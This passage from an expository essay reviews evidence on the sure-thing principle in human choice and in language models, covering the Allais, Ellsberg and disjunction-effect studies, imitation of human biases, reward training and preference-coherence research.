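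Gelastopoulos and Le Mens locate the error in the phrase "accept, given a win". If a student in the unknown condition has won but hasn't heard, the win can't affect the student's answer, so the chance of accepting given a win is the same as the chance of accepting in that condition. The 69 percent comes from students who had heard that they won, and the law doesn't link the two situations.

In one example, a group has two types of people in equal numbers. One type gambles only after hearing of a win, and the other only after hearing of a loss. Half the group gambles in each known case and nobody does in the unknown case, even though everyone obeys the sure-thing principle. In the opposite example, half the people gamble in both known cases but not in the unknown one, and the other half do the reverse. Everyone breaks the principle, yet the group rate is 50 percent in all three cases. Comparing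 group rates would fail the first group and pass the second, so it is a poor test of whether people obey the principle.

*Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability* accepts this argument if "win" or "compete" refers to what actually happened, but points out that the law then places no useful limit on how people decide. It proposes letting the events describe what a player expects instead. The usual calculation then assumes that every player who doesn't know the other's move is privately certain of it. Once players can have intermediate expectations, and can behave differently when they do, ordinary probability can reproduce the Prisoner's Dilemma results. This shows that classical probability is compatible with the data, but the fit doesn't support the model, because it can reproduce any three rates strictly between 0 and 1.

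The quantum-style models borrow the mathematics of quantum mechanics, without any claim in the calculation itself about physical processes in the brain. A person who doesn't know the exam result is in a superposition, which is a combination of the "passed" and "failed" states and not an unknown one of the two. With equal weights, the chance of buying the Hawaii trip becomes

P(buy, unknown) = ½ [P(buy, passed) + P(buy, failed)] + interference

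The average of 54 and 57 percent is 55.5 percent, so the interference term has to be −23.5 percentage points. Aerts and colleagues get this by setting an adjustable angle to about 122 degrees. They calculate the angle from the result the model is supposed to explain, so the exact fit is not evidence for the model. The test of Broekaert and colleagues' model was harder because the model had to fit different stakes, both orders of questions and two kinds of participant. It described the main features of their data, while a closely matched classical model and a standard utility model did not. This is evidence about how to model shifts in group rates, but the study found no violation of the sure-thing principle.

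### Whether people keep their choices

If people correct an inconsistency as soon as they notice it, it is probably a slip, but if they defend it, it may express something they value. Savage himself first gave the Allais answers. He then wrote the problems out as numbered tickets, decided that his choice in the second problem had been an error, and changed it. For the urn problem, however, Ellsberg reported that Savage was among the people who, after reflection, still wanted to make the choices that break the principle.

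In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Tversky gave students Allais and Ellsberg problems along with written arguments for and against obeying the axiom, then let them choose again. Most of those who had broken the axiom kept their choices, and the arguments did not make the students as a whole more likely to obey it.

Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck reached a different result in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). Their participants first said which rules they wanted their decisions to follow, with money depending on the answer. Independence was one of the rules. Participants then chose between lotteries. Where their choices conflicted with a rule they had endorsed, they could change the choices, drop the rule, or leave both unchanged. Many had endorsed the standard axioms, and many revised their lottery choices to fit them.

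The different procedures probably explain much of the disagreement. Slovic and Tversky's students read a case for each side, so those who had broken the axiom saw a respectable defence of their choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants saw that their choice conflicted with a rule they had picked themselves, which makes the choice look like the mistake. Some may have revised only to appear consistent. At the least, people's reaction to a violation depends on how it is presented, and neither experiment shows that everyone regards the principle as binding or that everyone rejects it.

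### Which violations are well established

Ambiguity aversion has the firmest support. People show it with Ellsberg's urn and in a bet where the unknown urn could only improve their odds, although some of it may be a dislike of complicated lotteries. The common-ratio form of the Allais pattern is also real for the kinds of prizes and probabilities that experimenters have traditionally used, but people don't show it in risky choices generally, and random error has inflated older counts of these violations.

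The disjunction effect in the two-stage gamble is not well established. The Hawaii result is repeatable, but people can produce it without breaking the principle. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Shafir and Tversky's rates are possible only if some players chose inconsistently. It is less certain how those players reasoned, because they may have cared about more than the stated payoffs.

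## The views that models copy human inconsistencies or have their own

The human evidence carries over to AI agents most directly if models learn their habits of choosing from people. On one view, language models learn human inconsistencies from human text, and then again from human raters. On a rival view, models have their own inconsistencies, and resembling people on one famous problem is weak evidence that they will resemble people on another.

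### Why a good imitator would be inconsistent

In pretraining, a model does best on a given prompt when its probabilities match how often each continuation follows that prompt. If 69 percent of the continuations are "accept", the ideal model gives "accept" a probability of 0.69. Training treats each prompt separately and doesn't penalize inconsistent answers to related prompts.

Suppose a model learns to answer the second-gamble problem in the same proportions as Tversky and Shafir's students. It accepts the second gamble in 69 percent of runs when the prompt describes a win on the first, 59 percent when it describes a loss and 36 percent when the result is unknown. An experimenter who runs each prompt a few hundred times will find the disjunction effect at its original size. But each run is a separate sample from the group's answers, so the model doesn't represent any one gambler who wants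 to play after a win and after a loss but not when the result is unknown.

A model that imitates people can be inconsistent even when the people are not. In the consistent group described earlier, half the members gamble only after hearing of a win and half only after hearing of a loss. A model that copied this group would accept the gamble in half its runs after a win, in half its runs after a loss, and never when the result was unknown. If an experimenter counts three separate runs, one for each condition, as one participant, a quarter of these "participants" will accept in both known cases and decline in the unknown one, which no member of the group would do.

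These figures assume a sampling temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures make the more likely answer even more likely. At 0.5, the second-gamble rates become 83, 67 and 24 percent. Near zero, the model accepts every time in both known cases and declines every time in the unknown one, which turns a tendency across a group of people into a fixed pattern in the model.

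Next-word training visibly affects models' answers. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) describe a test in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list. It was right 97 percent of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17 percent when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. They also describe a test closer to the sure-thing principle. For any two events, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) must equal zero. When experimenters asked GPT-4 for the four probabilities, the total differed from zero in a systematic way that resembled people's errors. GPT-4's estimates also varied most between runs for events of moderate probability, as people's do. This second resemblance is weak evidence of copying, because any estimate confined between 0 and 1 has less room to vary near those limits.

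### Raters as a second source

After pretraining, developers often show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They use these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score r. In the usual set-up, the reward model learns scores that satisfy

P(rater prefers "accept") = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(accept) − r(decline)])

Suppose that raters preferred "accept" at the students' rates. The reward model's score for "accept" minus its score for "reject" would then be +0.80 after a win, +0.36 after a loss and −0.58 when the result is unknown. The reward model scores each answer together with its prompt, so it can fit all three differences perfectly without finding a utility for money that would make them consistent. The language model then trains on these scores.

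However, raters usually compare written advice, and someone who would decline the gamble may still prefer a well-argued case for accepting it. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) conjecture in *Behavioral Economics of AI* that human feedback partly explains why newer models' preferences look more human, but they don't test this.

### Evidence that models resemble people

Centaur was deliberately built to imitate people. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, using a dataset of 10.7 million choices that 60,092 people made in 160 psychology experiments. They wrote out every experiment as text and trained the model to predict only the words that recorded people's responses. They kept the data from a tenth of the participants out of training to test the model.

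The measure of error is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to people's actual choices. The error was 0.44 for Centaur, 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for a collection of specialised psychological models. Roughly speaking, Centaur gave the actual choices a probability of 64 percent and Llama gave them 56 percent.

Centaur also reproduced the range of behaviour people show in one learning task, where some repeat whatever was just rewarded, others plan ahead, and others mix the two. Each simulated run could draw on its own earlier choices, which allowed it to keep to one style. This limits the imitation argument somewhat, because a model that imitates people should be about as consistent as one person when it can see its earlier answers. Its answers vary like those of a group of people only when the prompts are separate.

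Binz, Akata and colleagues' 2024 preprint, *Centaur*, gives separate figures for a large set of choices between gambles. Centaur's error was 0.43, the original Llama's was 0.53 and a prospect-theory model's was 0.66. So even before fine-tuning, Llama predicted people's choices better than the prospect-theory model did, as one would expect if it had picked up human habits from ordinary text. But random guessing would score 0.69, so this version of prospect theory did little better than chance. The language models also had the advantage of reading each person's earlier choices. When Binz and colleagues had Centaur predict each choice separately, it only matched the specialised model.

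They also tried three versions of Llama that other developers had tuned for purposes such as following instructions and reasoning. None predicted human choices better than the original Llama. Most people use models tuned for such purposes, so Centaur is a poor substitute for studying those models. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that judging a fine-tuned model's performance in experiments requires examining its training data carefully. Centaur was trained on human choices, so its success shows that a language model can learn those choices in detail, but not that a model will choose as people do without such training.

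Bini and colleagues tested ordinary models. They put sixteen classic questions to twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, all released between 2022 and 2024 and long since superseded. Each model answered each question 100 times at a temperature of 0.5. Six questions concern preferences, such as whether to bet on an urn with unknown contents. Ten concern beliefs, such as whether a small or a large hospital has more days on which over 60 percent of the babies are boys. (The small one does, because small samples vary more.) Bini and colleagues counted an answer as rational if it fitted expected utility and correct probabilities, and as human-like if it was irrational in the way that people's answers typically are. The four large, newer models did as follows:

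| Model | Preference questions with mostly human-like answers | Belief questions with mostly rational answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 of 6 | 8 of 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 of 6 | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 of 6 | 10 of 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 of 6 | 5 of 10 |

These models were 27 percentage points more likely than their predecessors to give human-like answers about preferences, and 41 points more likely to give rational answers about beliefs. They were also 21 points more likely than smaller models of their own generation to give human-like answers about preferences, but that difference was not statistically significant.

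Plain imitation can't explain both the belief and the preference results, because people get many of the belief questions wrong. A modified version of the view might explain both. Text contains a lot of correct statistics, so a better predictor can learn the right answer to the hospital question. Whether to take a bet has no such agreed answer, which leaves more room for human habits. The Allais problems are about preferences, so if this is right, newer models should show the human pattern on them more often.

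One of the six preference questions is a version of Ellsberg's problem. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 in an unknown mix. The model picks an urn for a $20 bet on red, and then picks again for a $20 bet on black. All four large models took the known urn both times in every one of their 100 runs. Human samples are rarely so uniform, though a low temperature would exaggerate a majority preference in this way. The result also does not by itself show a violation of P2, because someone who thinks red and black equally likely in the unknown urn is indifferent between the urns and can take the known one twice without breaking P2. The prompt asked for one urn or the other, so a model could not report indifference.

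### Why models might have inconsistencies of their own

Much of a model's training text about these problems comes from papers and textbooks, which report the percentages, explain what went wrong and often work out an answer. A model that imitated this text perfectly would therefore not answer exactly as people do. Suppose that half the relevant text gives the students' answers at the original rates, while the other half recommends accepting the second gamble in all three cases because it is worth $50 on average. The model would accept in about 85 percent of runs after a win, 80 percent after a loss and 68 percent when the result is unknown. The rate still drops in the unknown case, but unlike among the students, the majority accepts in all three cases.

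Telling a model about a bias does not reliably remove it, though. Bini and colleagues gave models a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and told them to avoid those mistakes. On three questions about prospect theory, rational answers fell by about 29 percentage points and human-like answers rose by about 20, compared with a prompt that only told the model to act as a rational investor. This favours the inheritance view, because a program that predicts text may well follow a description of how people choose with an example of the same behaviour.

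Ku and colleagues report that models also expected people to choose between gambles much more rationally than they do. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, their own choices were almost completely rational. Without written reasoning, their choices were noisy and sometimes did not take the probabilities into account. An agent that ignores probabilities will be inconsistent, but there is no particular reason to expect its choices to follow the Allais pattern.

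The usual explanations of human choices fit models badly. People may take the certain million because they would regret ending up with nothing, or turn down a gamble because they fear the loss. They may also lack the attention to think through each case. A model has nothing to win or lose in these tests, and it can refer back to the whole prompt as it answers. Those who think models copy human inconsistencies can reply that a model can imitate people's answers without sharing their feelings. That is a good reply for familiar problems, but on an unfamiliar one the model has no human answers to copy. It has to extend the pattern itself, and it may do so differently from a person who would actually feel regret.

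Later training may also give models new habits. If graders reward cautious, well-argued answers, a model could learn to take the safe option and justify it. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports choices that fit this idea. When a gamble and a sure sum had the same expected value, most of the nine models took the gamble in only 11 to 38 percent of trials. Yet their loss aversion, the weight on a loss relative to an equal gain, was between 0.88 and 1.59, compared with about 2 in people. So the models were cautious without much of the loss aversion that psychologists use to explain human caution. Caution alone doesn't violate the sure-thing principle, since a model that always took the safer option would choose A and C in the Allais problems.

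*Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) found that prospect theory described larger models better than smaller ones, which supports the view that models copy human inconsistencies. But some models gave losses more weight than gains, and others gave them less. If all the models had learned the same human habit from much the same text, they should at least have differed from equal weighting in the same direction.

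### High scores and unusual bets

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 with 360 people on three standard psychological tasks, reworded to make them harder to recognise. In one task, players learn by trial and error which of four decks of cards pay best in the long run, and all five models did better than the people. In another, players match cards by a rule that changes without warning, and four of the five did better.

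In the third task, players know the probabilities. A computer hides a coin in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue. The player sees how many boxes are each colour, guesses the colour of the coin's box and stakes between 5 and 95 percent of their points. The models almost always guessed the more common colour, while people did so less reliably. People staked little when the split was 6 to 4 and much more as the split became more uneven. The models adjusted their stakes far less. At every split, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 staked around 90 percent and Claude staked over 60 percent. GPT-4o generally stayed below 50 percent, and Gemini was usually below 30. Three models outscored the people, GPT-4o matched them and Gemini did worse.

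Always staking the maximum gives the highest expected score, so o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 played close to the best policy for a player who cares only about points. GPT-4o's flat, middling stakes are harder to justify, because a consistently risk-averse player should generally stake more as the odds improve. Its stakes look like the result of a rule of thumb that people don't use.

Li and colleagues also estimated how much each player distorted probabilities. If a fraction r of the boxes are red, a player with no bias towards either colour treats the chance of red as

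r^α / (r^α + (1 − r)^α)

An α of 1 means no distortion, and higher values make likely events seem likelier and unlikely ones less likely. The average α was 2.9 for people and between 4.3 and 5.0 for the models, so a true chance of 60 percent counted as about 77 percent for people and 85 to 88 percent for the models.

This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the fitted model uses the same formula for the probability that the player guesses red. A player who correctly always guesses the more common colour gets a very high α, whatever they believe about the odds. The procedure also capped α at 5, and several of the models' averages are close to that limit.

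The common-ratio problem gives another reason for doubt. If α is 5, an agent treats an 80 percent chance as 99.9 percent. If it values money in proportion to its amount, it will therefore choose an 80 percent chance of $4,000 over a sure $3,000. But it treats a 25 percent chance as 0.4 percent and a 20 percent chance as 0.1 percent. It therefore values a 25 percent chance of $3,000 at about $12 and a 20 percent chance of $4,000 at about $4, and chooses the chance of $3,000. These choices are the reverse of the common-ratio effect. An α of 2.9 implies the same reversal, yet people show the usual effect far more often than its reverse. The estimate therefore describes how players behave in the box task but is a poor general measure of how they treat probabilities.

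The flat stakes are better evidence that models have a pattern of their own. GPT-4o kept its stakes flat across 19 versions of the task, which varied the temperature, the scoring, the story and the role assigned in the prompt. Li and colleagues tried these versions only on GPT-4o, and none of their tasks tests the sure-thing principle directly.

### What each view predicts

Both views allow models to break the principle, so a violation alone doesn't decide between them. The details of the violation can:

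| | Models copy people | Models have their own pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | The human direction in every model: the Allais pattern, known odds over unknown ones, fewer acceptances when the result is unknown | Possibly the reverse, and possibly different from one model to another |
| Size | Close to human rates at a temperature of 1 and more extreme at lower temperatures; largest on the problems where people's effect is largest | Unrelated to human rates |
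| Stability | Changes in wording matter when they matter to people | The effect depends on details that people ignore, or persists where people change their choices |

The view that models copy human inconsistencies is easier to prove wrong than the view that they have their own, because almost any result fits some version of the second view. Results give the second view real support only if its defenders predict a specific pattern in advance, such as a steady preference for the safe option.

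The size of a model's effect on the second gamble is a useful test because the famous original result often fails to replicate. A model that shows a drop as large as the original is closer to the literature about people than to the people in the replications. The Hawaii problem can't distinguish a match to the literature from a match to people, because its result does replicate.

Tests of stability need new versions of the old problems. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) proposes that models acquired human biases along with human language, in which case removing the language should weaken those biases. The study presented decisions to five models, first in a range of scenarios and then as bare mathematics. The models' choices depended on how the scenarios and options were described, and on whether they involved gains or losses. That fits the proposal, but it would also fit a model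 that was merely sensitive to wording. Evidence that the same changes of wording moved people and models in the same direction would be more informative.

*Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) uses the St. Petersburg game, in which the prize doubles with each coin toss until the run ends. The average prize is infinite, yet people will pay only a modest sum to play. A model can easily name a modest sum too, so the paper tests whether its bids stay coherent when the structure of the game changes. An experimenter could test the sure-thing principle in the same way, by changing the prizes, probabilities and story while keeping a common consequence. The prompt should not ask the model to play a human participant, as a benchmark for simulating people does, because that encourages the model to copy human answers.

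The common-ratio effect suits this kind of test well because people show it mainly within the traditional range of prizes and probabilities. A model that copies people should lose the effect outside that range, whereas one that has generalized from the textbook example should still show it.

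## The view that training for reward removes the inconsistencies

A third view puts more weight on reward than on what a model picks up from text and from its raters. It holds that training a model hard enough for reward should remove whatever inconsistencies it started with, because an agent that maximises expected return can't violate the sure-thing principle. The claim about maximisers is a theorem, but whether training removes the inconsistencies depends on what earns the reward and on how close training gets to the maximum.

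### Why maximising expected return rules out a violation

Suppose an agent can't see which state s it is in, and gives each state a probability b(s). Write Q(s, a) for the average return from taking action a in state s. The value of the action to the agent is the belief-weighted sum

Q(b, a) = Σ b(s) × Q(s, a)

If the agent learns that event E holds, it drops the states outside E and scales up the other probabilities until they add to one. Call the result b(E), and call the corresponding beliefs after learning that E does not hold b(not E). With p for the probability of E, the sum splits in two, just as expected utility did:

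Q(b, a) = p × Q(b(E), a) + (1 − p) × Q(b(not E), a)

So if an action has the higher value under both b(E) and b(not E), it also has the higher value under b, whatever p is. For example, a delivery robot might earn 8 by road and 6 through the park on a wet day, and 5 by road and 4 through the park on a dry day. The road is better by 2 on a wet day and by 1 on a dry day, so it is better on average whatever the probability of a wet day.

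The short proof depends on four assumptions. First, b must be the same for both actions, which fails if one of them makes the event more likely. Second, Q(s, a) must be the same whether or not the agent knows the state. This holds if the episode ends after the action or if the agent is comparing complete plans, but not if the agent can use knowledge of the state in later moves or if a grader's reward depends on what the agent knew when it chose. Third, the agent must weight returns by their probabilities rather than, say, consider only the worst case. Fourth, it must choose the action with the highest value.

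### Which goals a reward can express

Averaging over states already assumes independence, so the proof can't show that every sensible goal obeys it. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, if true, would establish this, because it holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of some reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out the conditions under which the hypothesis is true. It treats a goal as a ranking of gambles over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. A reward function can reproduce the ranking if and only if the ranking satisfies five axioms. Four of these, including independence, are von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

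The fifth axiom concerns time. Putting the same first step t in front of two histories must multiply the strength of the preference between them by some factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, so it can weaken the preference but not reverse it. The utility of a history that starts with t and continues with h is then

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for the step. A goal like "do something different in each of the two rooms" fails this axiom, because the best action in the second room depends on what happened in the first. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives a related result for a plain sum of rewards, which is enough only if preferences satisfy an additivity axiom on top of the first four.

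So a goal must satisfy independence before anyone can turn it into a reward. A designer who wanted an agent to show the Allais pattern could not produce it by attaching a fixed reward to each sum of money. Bowling and colleagues also give a more practical example. The goal of maximising one reward while keeping the average of another above a minimum can violate independence too. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that researchers should be open to other ways of describing goals.

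Bowling and colleagues don't regard human inconsistency as a counterexample, because a person can have a goal that fits the axioms and pursue it badly. This fairly describes Savage, who took back his answer to the second Allais choice, but not the students who stood by their violations after reading Slovic and Tversky's arguments.

### Consistent in reward, inconsistent in money

The guarantee is in units of reward, and an agent can satisfy it while breaking the principle in dollars. Suppose that graders give an answer one point for every $1 million of the prize, plus a bonus of half a point if the chosen option can't leave the client with nothing. The Allais options then score as follows:

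| Option | Expected prize ($ million) | Bonus | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First problem: A | 1.00 | 0.5 | 1.50 |
| First problem: B | 1.39 | none | 1.39 |
| Second problem: C | 0.11 | none | 0.11 |
| Second problem: D | 0.50 | none | 0.50 |

An agent that perfectly maximises this reward chooses A and D, which is the Allais pattern. These choices don't violate the sure-thing principle in terms of reward, because A and B no longer have a common consequence on tickets 12 to 100 (A earns 1.5 there and B earns 1). They still violate it in terms of money, and further training will only make the violation more reliable. The bonus is plausible, since people who rate financial advice may well prefer the careful answer.

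Making consistent choices about money wouldn't make the agent useful either. An agent rewarded one point per dollar would stake a client's house on any coin toss with slightly favourable terms, without violating the sure-thing principle. Andrews (2026) writes in *Revealed Rationality* that a model can satisfy every axiom even if its probabilities and utilities are both terrible.

### Reward training that stays close to the original model

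In practice developers rarely train for reward alone. They subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it learned from, and that the penalty also keeps the answers varied. For a given prompt, training tries to maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β × Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

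where π₀(y) is the original probability of answer y, π(y) is the new one, r(y) is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best policy. Setting the derivative to zero, subject to the probabilities adding to one, gives

log π(y) = log π₀(y) + r(y)/β + constant

With only two answers, subtracting one equation from the other removes the constant:

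odds of accepting after training = odds before × exp([r(accept) − r(decline)] / β)

Suppose a model starts out accepting the second gamble at the same rates as Tversky and Shafir's students, and its reward is the average amount won. Accepting is worth $50 more than declining in all three versions, so training multiplies the odds of accepting by the same factor in each.

| Factor | Won the first gamble | Lost it | Result unknown |
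|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original model) | 69% | 59% | 36% |
| 2 | 82% | 74% | 53% |
| 20 | 98% | 97% | 92% |

With a factor of 2, the model accepts in most runs of every version, so its majority choices no longer violate the principle. But the gap between its acceptance rates after a win and when the result is unknown only falls from 33 points to 29. Even with a factor of 20, the gap is still 6 points. Whatever the factor, the odds of accepting after a win remain about four times the odds when the result is unknown. Reward training of this kind makes the inconsistency harder to see by raising acceptance in every version, but doesn't correct it.

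The disjunction effect can therefore return when little reward is at stake. If the factor is 20 for a gamble worth $50 more than declining, it is only about 1.35 for one worth $5 more. A model with the same starting rates would accept the less valuable gamble in 75, 66 and 43 percent of runs.

The common-ratio problem has a similar weakness. If the original model picks at random between the sure $3,000 and the 80 percent chance of $4,000, and also between the scaled-down versions, the formula becomes the logistic error model described earlier, with reward in place of utility. Training has less influence on the scaled-down choice, so counting pairs of separate runs could show a false common-ratio effect even though the reward is consistent.

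All of this, including the proof, assumes that the reward for accepting does not depend on what the agent has been told. That assumption fails if the reward model has learned the raters' inconsistency. If raters choose at the students' rates and the agent starts at those rates too, a penalty weight of 1 produces acceptance rates of 83, 67 and 24 percent in the three versions. Stronger training makes the violation larger, and lowering the weight to 0.1 produces rates of more than 99, 98 and less than 1 percent.

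*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) also warns that raters' biases can enter the reward model and then the language model, sometimes in amplified form. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) provides some older evidence for this. It compared models before and after tuning on instructions or human feedback, and found that tuning introduced or strengthened three biases. One was the certainty effect, the extra appeal of a sure prize, which psychologists use to explain the Allais pattern. Those models are long out of date, but the result suggests that training for reward can teach a model to favor sure things because the people rating it do.

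### How far a trained policy falls short of the optimum

Even with a consistent reward, the theorem covers only the best possible policy. A neural network receives "you won", "you lost" and "you don't know yet" as three different inputs, and its design doesn't force the value it computes for the third to be an average of the other two. Suppose the true value of accepting is 1 higher than that of declining in each case, but each estimated value can be off by 0.6. The estimated difference can then be off by 1.2, so in the unknown case it may come out at −0.2, and the agent would decline. The principle is guaranteed to hold only where the true differences are more than twice the largest possible error in each estimate.

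Training may do little to correct rare mistakes. If one prompt in 10,000 leaves the result unknown, and a wrong answer to it loses 1 point, fixing the mistake raises the average return by 0.0001 points. Training does not directly correct mistakes on kinds of problems it never includes, so the agent's behaviour on them depends on how it generalises.

That is a concern for decisions under uncertainty. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) note in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that most research on reward training for reasoning has used tasks with definite answers, such as mathematics and coding. They tested it on events that involve chance. In one experiment, a very small model chose a probability from 1 to 99 percent that the answer would be yes for each of 20 categories of question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability it had given to the actual answer, so the best policy was to report the true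 rate of yes answers. Models trained with two standard methods did so, but models trained with a third, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), predicted 1 percent for every category with a true rate below 50 percent and 99 percent for every category with a rate above it.

The same thing happened on a larger scale when Bereket and Leskovec trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to predict the results of gene experiments. The average gap between predicted and observed frequencies was 29 percentage points with GRPO and 4 or less with the other methods. They traced the problem to a step in which GRPO divides each reward by the spread of rewards within a group of answers, and removing that step fixed it.

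An agent that acted on such forecasts could show the common-ratio effect, a violation seen in people, for a reason that has nothing to do with people. Given a choice between a sure $3,000 and a gamble with a true 45 percent chance of $10,000, it would treat the chance as 1 percent, value the gamble at $100 and take the $3,000. If both chances were divided by four, to 25 percent and 11.25 percent, it would treat each as 1 percent and choose the gamble on $10,000.

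*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that relaxing the drift penalty creates a different problem, because when the penalty weight is small, training tends to collapse onto a few answers that earn the reward instead of reaching the theoretical optimum. The bottom row of the table of acceptance rates is therefore a prediction for an ideal policy, and real training may produce a different one.

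Reward training sometimes makes a model more consistent even when that isn't the goal. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), researchers rewarded Qwen3-8B for forecasting events and then checked whether its answers to related questions were consistent. On a measure of how much someone could profit from contradictions between the answers, violations fell by 15 percent overall, but the change was uneven. Violations fell by 75 percent on questions about two events both happening, while consistency between a statement and its negation got worse.

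*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) tested 15 recent models and found that their forecasts are still incoherent to varying degrees. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, a set of bets against its answers to 14 questions about a stock on a given day guaranteed an average profit of 0.2 percent of the amount staked. The guaranteed profit reached 1 percent in 6 of 100 cases. These profits are small but too large to come from rounding.

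### Whether coherence grows with capability

The best-known evidence that models are becoming consistent comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 percent fall in global poverty, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them, showing each pair in both orders. They then fitted a statistical model that gives every outcome an average utility and some random variation, and tested it on held-back choices. The fit was better for more capable models. Cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, fell below 1 percent of sampled triples in the largest models.

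The test that comes closest to testing independence used lotteries. Mazeika and colleagues estimated the utility of a lottery, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, from a model's choices and compared it with the average utility of the prizes. They also tested events with no stated probabilities, such as a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election, whose utility should equal the average over the possible Democratic winners. In both versions, the mismatch was smaller in more capable models, as measured by scores on a broad knowledge exam. If the mismatch shrank to zero, the model's preferences would satisfy independence.

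However, an agent can have a small average mismatch and still show the Allais pattern. On a scale where winning nothing is worth 0, $1 million is worth 0.95 and $5 million is worth 1, option A is worth 0.95 and option B 0.9455. An error of half a percent of the scale can therefore reverse the first choice without changing the second, so experimenters need to look for the reversal itself.

We also can't attribute the trend to reward training, because more capable models differ from weaker ones in size, data and later training all at once. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that capable models have similar utilities because they share pretraining data.

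In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue that the test was too easy. They took 100 of the original outcomes, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, and had models choose between each version and 30 fixed alternatives. A coherent model should choose a better version of an outcome at least as often as a worse one. Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5 percent of the seven-version sequences met this condition at every step. Among versions of GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning, the figure was 25 percent for the smallest, 54 percent for the middle one and 41 percent for the largest, so coherence did not consistently increase with size. Turning reasoning on raised all three figures.

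In Ajayi and colleagues' data, the pretrained version of GLM-4.5, an open model, passed in 10 percent of sequences, and the tuned version passed in about 80 percent with reasoning off. Much of this difference may come from the measure rather than from later training removing inconsistencies. Ajayi and colleagues scored the pretrained model from its probabilities, which can dip slightly at any step, and its results fitted a rising curve about as well as the tuned model's did. The pass rate also partly measures decisiveness, since a model that always picks the fixed alternative passes every time because its rate stays at zero.

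Other replies are also mixed. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) inferred preferences from models' actions rather than their stated preferences, and again found more coherence in more capable models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, reproduced the consistent stated choices, but found that models did no better work when promised an outcome they ranked highly than when promised one they ranked low or nothing at all. If that result holds, consistency on a questionnaire is weak evidence about how an agent will act on a task. Andrews calls the finding that coherence emerges with scale "contested", which seems right.

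### The 2023 budget-choice study of GPT

People still cite an earlier result as evidence that language models are rational. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 Turbo divide 100 points between two goods 25 times, at varying prices. In one version the goods were two risky assets, and in others they were money now or later, money for oneself or a stranger, and meat or tomatoes. The model scored higher for rationality than a group of 347 people who took the same kind of test. Its score dropped significantly when the prompt quoted prices the other way round, or offered a list of 11 options instead of a free choice.

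The score measures how closely the choices fit some utility function. If the model buys bundle x when it could have afforded y, it shouldn't later buy y when x would have cost less. The average score was above 0.997, where 1 means no such contradiction occurred. GPT-3.5 is outdated by late 2026, but the larger problem is that this test can't detect a violation of the sure-thing principle.

There are two states, and each of the two risky assets pays in one of them. Two acts that share a consequence in one state can therefore differ only in the other. P2 then requires only that more money in that state be better, whatever the shared payoff. Any utility function that rises with both payoffs satisfies P2, including one that departs from expected utility by putting extra weight on the better outcome. The conflicts with P2 in the Allais tickets and Ellsberg's urn both depend on having three groups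 of states.

Adding a third asset alone would not be enough, because the score would still allow any increasing utility function over the three payoffs. Andrews recommends a stricter test by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito. A risk-averse person who maximises expected utility buys each asset until the probability of its state, times the value of one more dollar in that state, is proportional to the asset's price. The test checks whether one set of probabilities and one utility curve can explain every portfolio. As of August 2026, Andrews could find no one who had run it on a language model.

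## The view that a rational agent may break the principle

Training an AI agent to stop violating the sure-thing principle improves the agent only if the violations are mistakes, and some economists and philosophers deny that they always are. They think people who give the Allais or Ellsberg answers may be responding sensibly to features of a choice that expected utility theory leaves out. An AI agent could respond to the same features, either because it learned to from people or because its designers built it to.

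### Allais on certainty and complementary chances

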